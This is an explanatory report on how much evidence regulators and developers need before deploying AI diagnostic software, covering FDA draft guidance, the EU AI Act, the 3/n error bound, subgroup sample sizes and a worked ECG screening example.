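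Comparing answers from several models would often not have exposed the errors. In 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer. *AcuityBench* (2026) found a similar problem in 217 cases of ambiguous urgency. It pooled repeated answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 91% of the cases more than half of the answers agreed. Human raters reached comparable agreement in only 8%.

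*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) uses psychiatric cases to test whether language models wait for more information when they should. Even the most accurate models often diagnosed too early and rarely asked for clarification. Two models with special medical training, Med42-8B and MedGemma-27B, made the same mistakes and were among the least accurate. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason improved its diagnoses but did not fix its errors about when to abstain. Changing the prompts mostly replaced premature diagnoses with unnecessary abstentions.

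## What evidence is required before deployment, and what would suffice?

A company usually needs a regulator's permission to sell diagnostic software. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which mainly asks for evidence of how well a device performs on average. Even excellent evidence of this kind can leave a doctor unsure how far to trust the result for one patient.

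### Average performance and one patient's result

Suppose a device is right about 950 of 1,000 test patients. Its accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 93.5% to 96.3%. Testing more patients would narrow that interval but would not show which patients are likely to get a wrong answer.

To check the scores as well, the developer needs a reliability diagram, which takes more data. If the 1,000 patients fall evenly into ten ranges of scores, each range has only 100 patients. A range with 80 right answers is compatible with a true rate from 71% to 87%. So a study can be large enough to establish a device's accuracy but too small to show that its scores are reliable.

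### The FDA's draft guidance

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), the main US document on this evidence, recommends what manufacturers should submit. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Its recommendations will not be binding even after it is finalised.

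Most of the recommendations concern average performance. The FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate, and separate results by sex, age, race, disease severity, hospital and equipment. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data, and the FDA suggests at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Manufacturers should describe the uncertainty in the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of each test patient's true condition. If that standard comes from doctors' opinions, the manufacturer should measure how much the doctors disagree.

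For subgroups, the FDA recommends only "reasonable numbers" of patients. A study doesn't need enough patients to test performance in a subgroup statistically unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup.

The draft also covers the uncertainty of a device's outputs, but mostly as an aid to the FDA's reviewers. It suggests repeating the measurement on the same patient, with the same operator and equipment or with different ones, to see how much the output varies. This does not show whether the output is right because, as the FDA notes, such a study does not measure the reference standard. For example, a network that has learned to recognise portable X-ray machines could give the same healthy patient a pneumonia score of 0.95 every time.

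An appendix on validation comes closer to what a doctor needs, because it lists the calibration plot as one of several possible methods for devices that give a continuous risk score. But neither the appendix nor the labelling recommendations call for a device to show the probability that a particular patient's result is wrong.

The same appendix covers software that rejects poor images. The rejected cases may be the difficult ones, so leaving them out can make a device look better than it is. The FDA recommends recalculating the results as if the device had got every rejected case wrong. If the software rejects images from 100 of 1,000 patients and the device makes 18 errors on the other 900, its error rate is 2% without the rejected cases and 11.8% if they all count as errors.

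### The FDA's example device

The draft ends with a model summary for a hypothetical device. The device uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart muscle. It reports that the disease is present, that it is not likely, or that the recording failed a quality check. It does not give the probability that the patient has the disease.

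| | Diseased | Healthy | Share of results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Present" | 4,200 | 3,400 | 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%) |
| "Not likely" | 800 | 16,600 | 95.4% (95.1% to 95.7%) |

The confidence intervals are narrow because the study has 25,000 patients, but they apply only where 20% of patients have the disease. If 1% had it and the device detected it equally well, only about 5% of its "present" results would be right, compared with 99.8% of its "not likely" results.

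Some subgroups are also tiny. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the study, or 75 people, of whom about 15 would have the disease. If the device detected 13 of the 15, its true sensitivity in that group could be from about 60% to 98%. The FDA asks for confidence intervals on subgroup results, which would show this uncertainty.

### Generative devices

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, says formal policy could take months or years.

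The FDA's discussion paper suggests assessing a device somewhat the way doctors are assessed. Developers would first test it on benchmarks, then confirm the results in more realistic clinical settings. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, lists ten proposed benchmark elements. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferring to a clinician, and under it false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. This element comes closer than most of the 2025 draft to setting a requirement for individual answers, but it doesn't specify a required error rate.

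Counting errors is harder when the output is free text. The discussion paper suggests comparing a device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with the work of a median clinician. It also allows another, independent language model to act as the judge. Innolitics favours this because it needs fewer human reviewers, and describes its own method of auditing such a judge, in which people must accept more than 95% of its decisions. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would make 150 mistakes on 3,000 answers. Such a judge may be accurate enough to compare two devices, but it cannot establish that a device makes fewer than 3 errors in 3,000.

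### European rules and a planned standard

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and manufacturers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess. The Act sets no maximum error rate and does not require an error probability for each patient. As passed, it would apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

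The standards bodies ISO and IEC also plan a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, on uncertainty quantification in AI systems. An agreed method would make manufacturers' figures easier to compare, though a hospital would still have to decide what error rate it can accept.

### What products disclose in practice

Products already in use give doctors very different information about a single case. IDx-DR gives a yes or no, the Siemens chest X-ray product gives a score from 1 to 10 whose meaning varied by finding, and another product withheld scores of 50 or below. Innolitics describes UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, as using a language model to handle the conversation and a fixed protocol to determine the outcome. With this design, the model doesn't need to estimate its own medical certainty, but the device has a much narrower use.

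There is far less evidence that AI devices improve patients' health than that they are accurate. An August 2026 analysis of 1,357 authorised AI devices found tests of patient outcomes for only three. An accurate device may not help patients if doctors ignore it or if earlier diagnosis doesn't change treatment.

### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose software answers $n$ cases without an error. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

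$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free cases. The FDA's draft uses two-sided intervals, which give a higher upper limit and so raise the number of cases needed to about 3,700.

Only cases that the software answers count towards the total. If it refers 40% of patients to a doctor, the developer needs 5,000 patients to get 3,000 answers. Several images of one patient don't count as separate cases, because the software is likely to make the same mistake on all of them.

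The 3,000 cases are also a minimum that most good devices would fail to meet. Software with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A larger study can allow a few errors:

| Errors found | Accepted cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 12 | 19,400 |

With 19,400 cases and up to 12 errors allowed, the same software would pass about 80% of the time. A developer should therefore plan a study whose size is closer to the bottom row than the top one.

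The labels have to be more accurate than the software. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, perfect software would appear to make about 3 errors in 3,000 cases and would have only a 5% chance of appearing to make none. Label errors can also hide the software's mistakes when the software and the doctor who labeled the case are wrong in the same way.

Each subgroup needs its own 3,000 error-free cases, so ten subgroups need 30,000. If the developer wants to be 95% sure that all ten bounds hold at once, each subgroup needs about 5,300. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, getting 3,000 cases by random sampling would take a sample of about 300,000, so the developer would have to recruit its members specifically.

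### A disease with 1% prevalence

The developer also needs a bound on the error rate for ill patients alone, because when a disease is rare, software can miss many of them and still have a low overall error rate. At 1% prevalence, a study of 3,000 patients would include about 30 who are ill. If the software makes no errors in the study, its overall error rate is probably below 0.1%, but it could still miss up to 9.5% of ill patients, because only 30 of the cases tested its ability to find the disease.

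| Claim about ill patients | Ill patients needed, none missed | Random sample at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

Developers can avoid needing the largest samples by adding ill patients from hospital archives. This is reasonable for measuring sensitivity, but archives contain only diagnosed patients. As in the simulation of German breast screening, developers therefore can't measure how the software performs on disease that every doctor missed. They also have to recalculate the share of correct results at the true prevalence.

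### A sufficient file for one device

Suppose a manufacturer develops a better version of the FDA's example device for use in general practices, where 1% of patients have the disease. The software would clear about 80% of patients without a cardiologist and send the rest for an echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound). It would also display each patient's risk. The manufacturer claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared patients have the disease.

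If the true rate among cleared patients is 0.05%, the manufacturer needs about 19,400 cleared patients to have a good chance of proving the claim, which means about 24,300 patients in total. About 243 of them would be ill, and the software could miss at most 12. The FDA's original example device, with a sensitivity of 84%, would miss about 39.

| Part of the file | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missed disease | An echocardiogram for every patient, including those cleared, at practices that supplied no training data |
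| Displayed risks | The observed disease rate in each range of scores, with confidence intervals |
| Rejected recordings | How many there were, what the echocardiograms showed, and results that count every ill patient among them as missed |
| Subgroups | The upper bound on the error rate for each group, plus extra ill patients from small groups |
| Stability | Two recordings from several hundred patients, and how often the result changes |
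| Use by doctors | A study of what doctors do with the results, and ideally a trial of patient outcomes |
| After launch | A plan for checking a random sample of cleared patients |

The FDA's example defines the disease as a heart wall at least 15 mm thick, so a small error in measuring a scan can change a borderline patient's label. If the readers wrongly called 1 in 1,000 healthy hearts thickened, about 19 cleared patients would look like misses even if the software were perfect. A second reader should therefore check every apparent miss. To avoid favouring the software, the second reader should also check other patients' borderline scans.

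Checking the displayed risks takes fewer patients because the claims are less extreme. With 500 patients in a range around 20%, the study could estimate the true rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Evidence for subgroups would often be weak, and the file would need to include that limitation. With 75 cleared patients from a small group and no misses, the upper bound is still 3.9%, almost 40 times the overall claim.

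### The cost of waiting

A study with 24,300 heart scans would be slow and expensive, and patients could go undiagnosed in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules that err "in either direction" risk delaying access to useful tools and discouraging investment. It supports basing the evidence required on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

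The objection is strong when the alternative is no test at all. Suppose practices currently find 300 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. The FDA's example device would find 840. About 0.2% of the patients it cleared would have the disease, so it would fail the 0.1% standard, but without the device, about 0.7% of the patients whom nobody investigates have the disease. Rejecting it would leave 540 more patients undiagnosed. The strict standard would make sense if the software instead replaced a cardiologist who misses very few cases.

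Innolitics proposes collecting less evidence before launch and more afterwards. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. The FDA asks in a discussion paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for monitoring, and the paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Monitoring is necessary anyway, since patients and equipment change. But the 3/*n* bound is the same after launch, and patients bear the harm of any errors while the cases accumulate.

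Local checks cannot quickly supply the missing evidence. The FDA's example device goes through a one-month trial at each new site. A site that records 1,000 ECGs in that month would have about ten ill patients at 1% prevalence. Even if the device found all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

A staged launch could meet much of the objection. At first the software would only flag patients for a scan, and doctors would treat everyone else as they do now, without seeing a "cleared" result. A random tenth of the unflagged patients would also have scans. If 200 practices each recorded 1,000 ECGs a year, they would supply about 16,000 of these scans annually. The software would start clearing patients by itself only after the manufacturer had the 19,400 it needs, which would take a little over a year.
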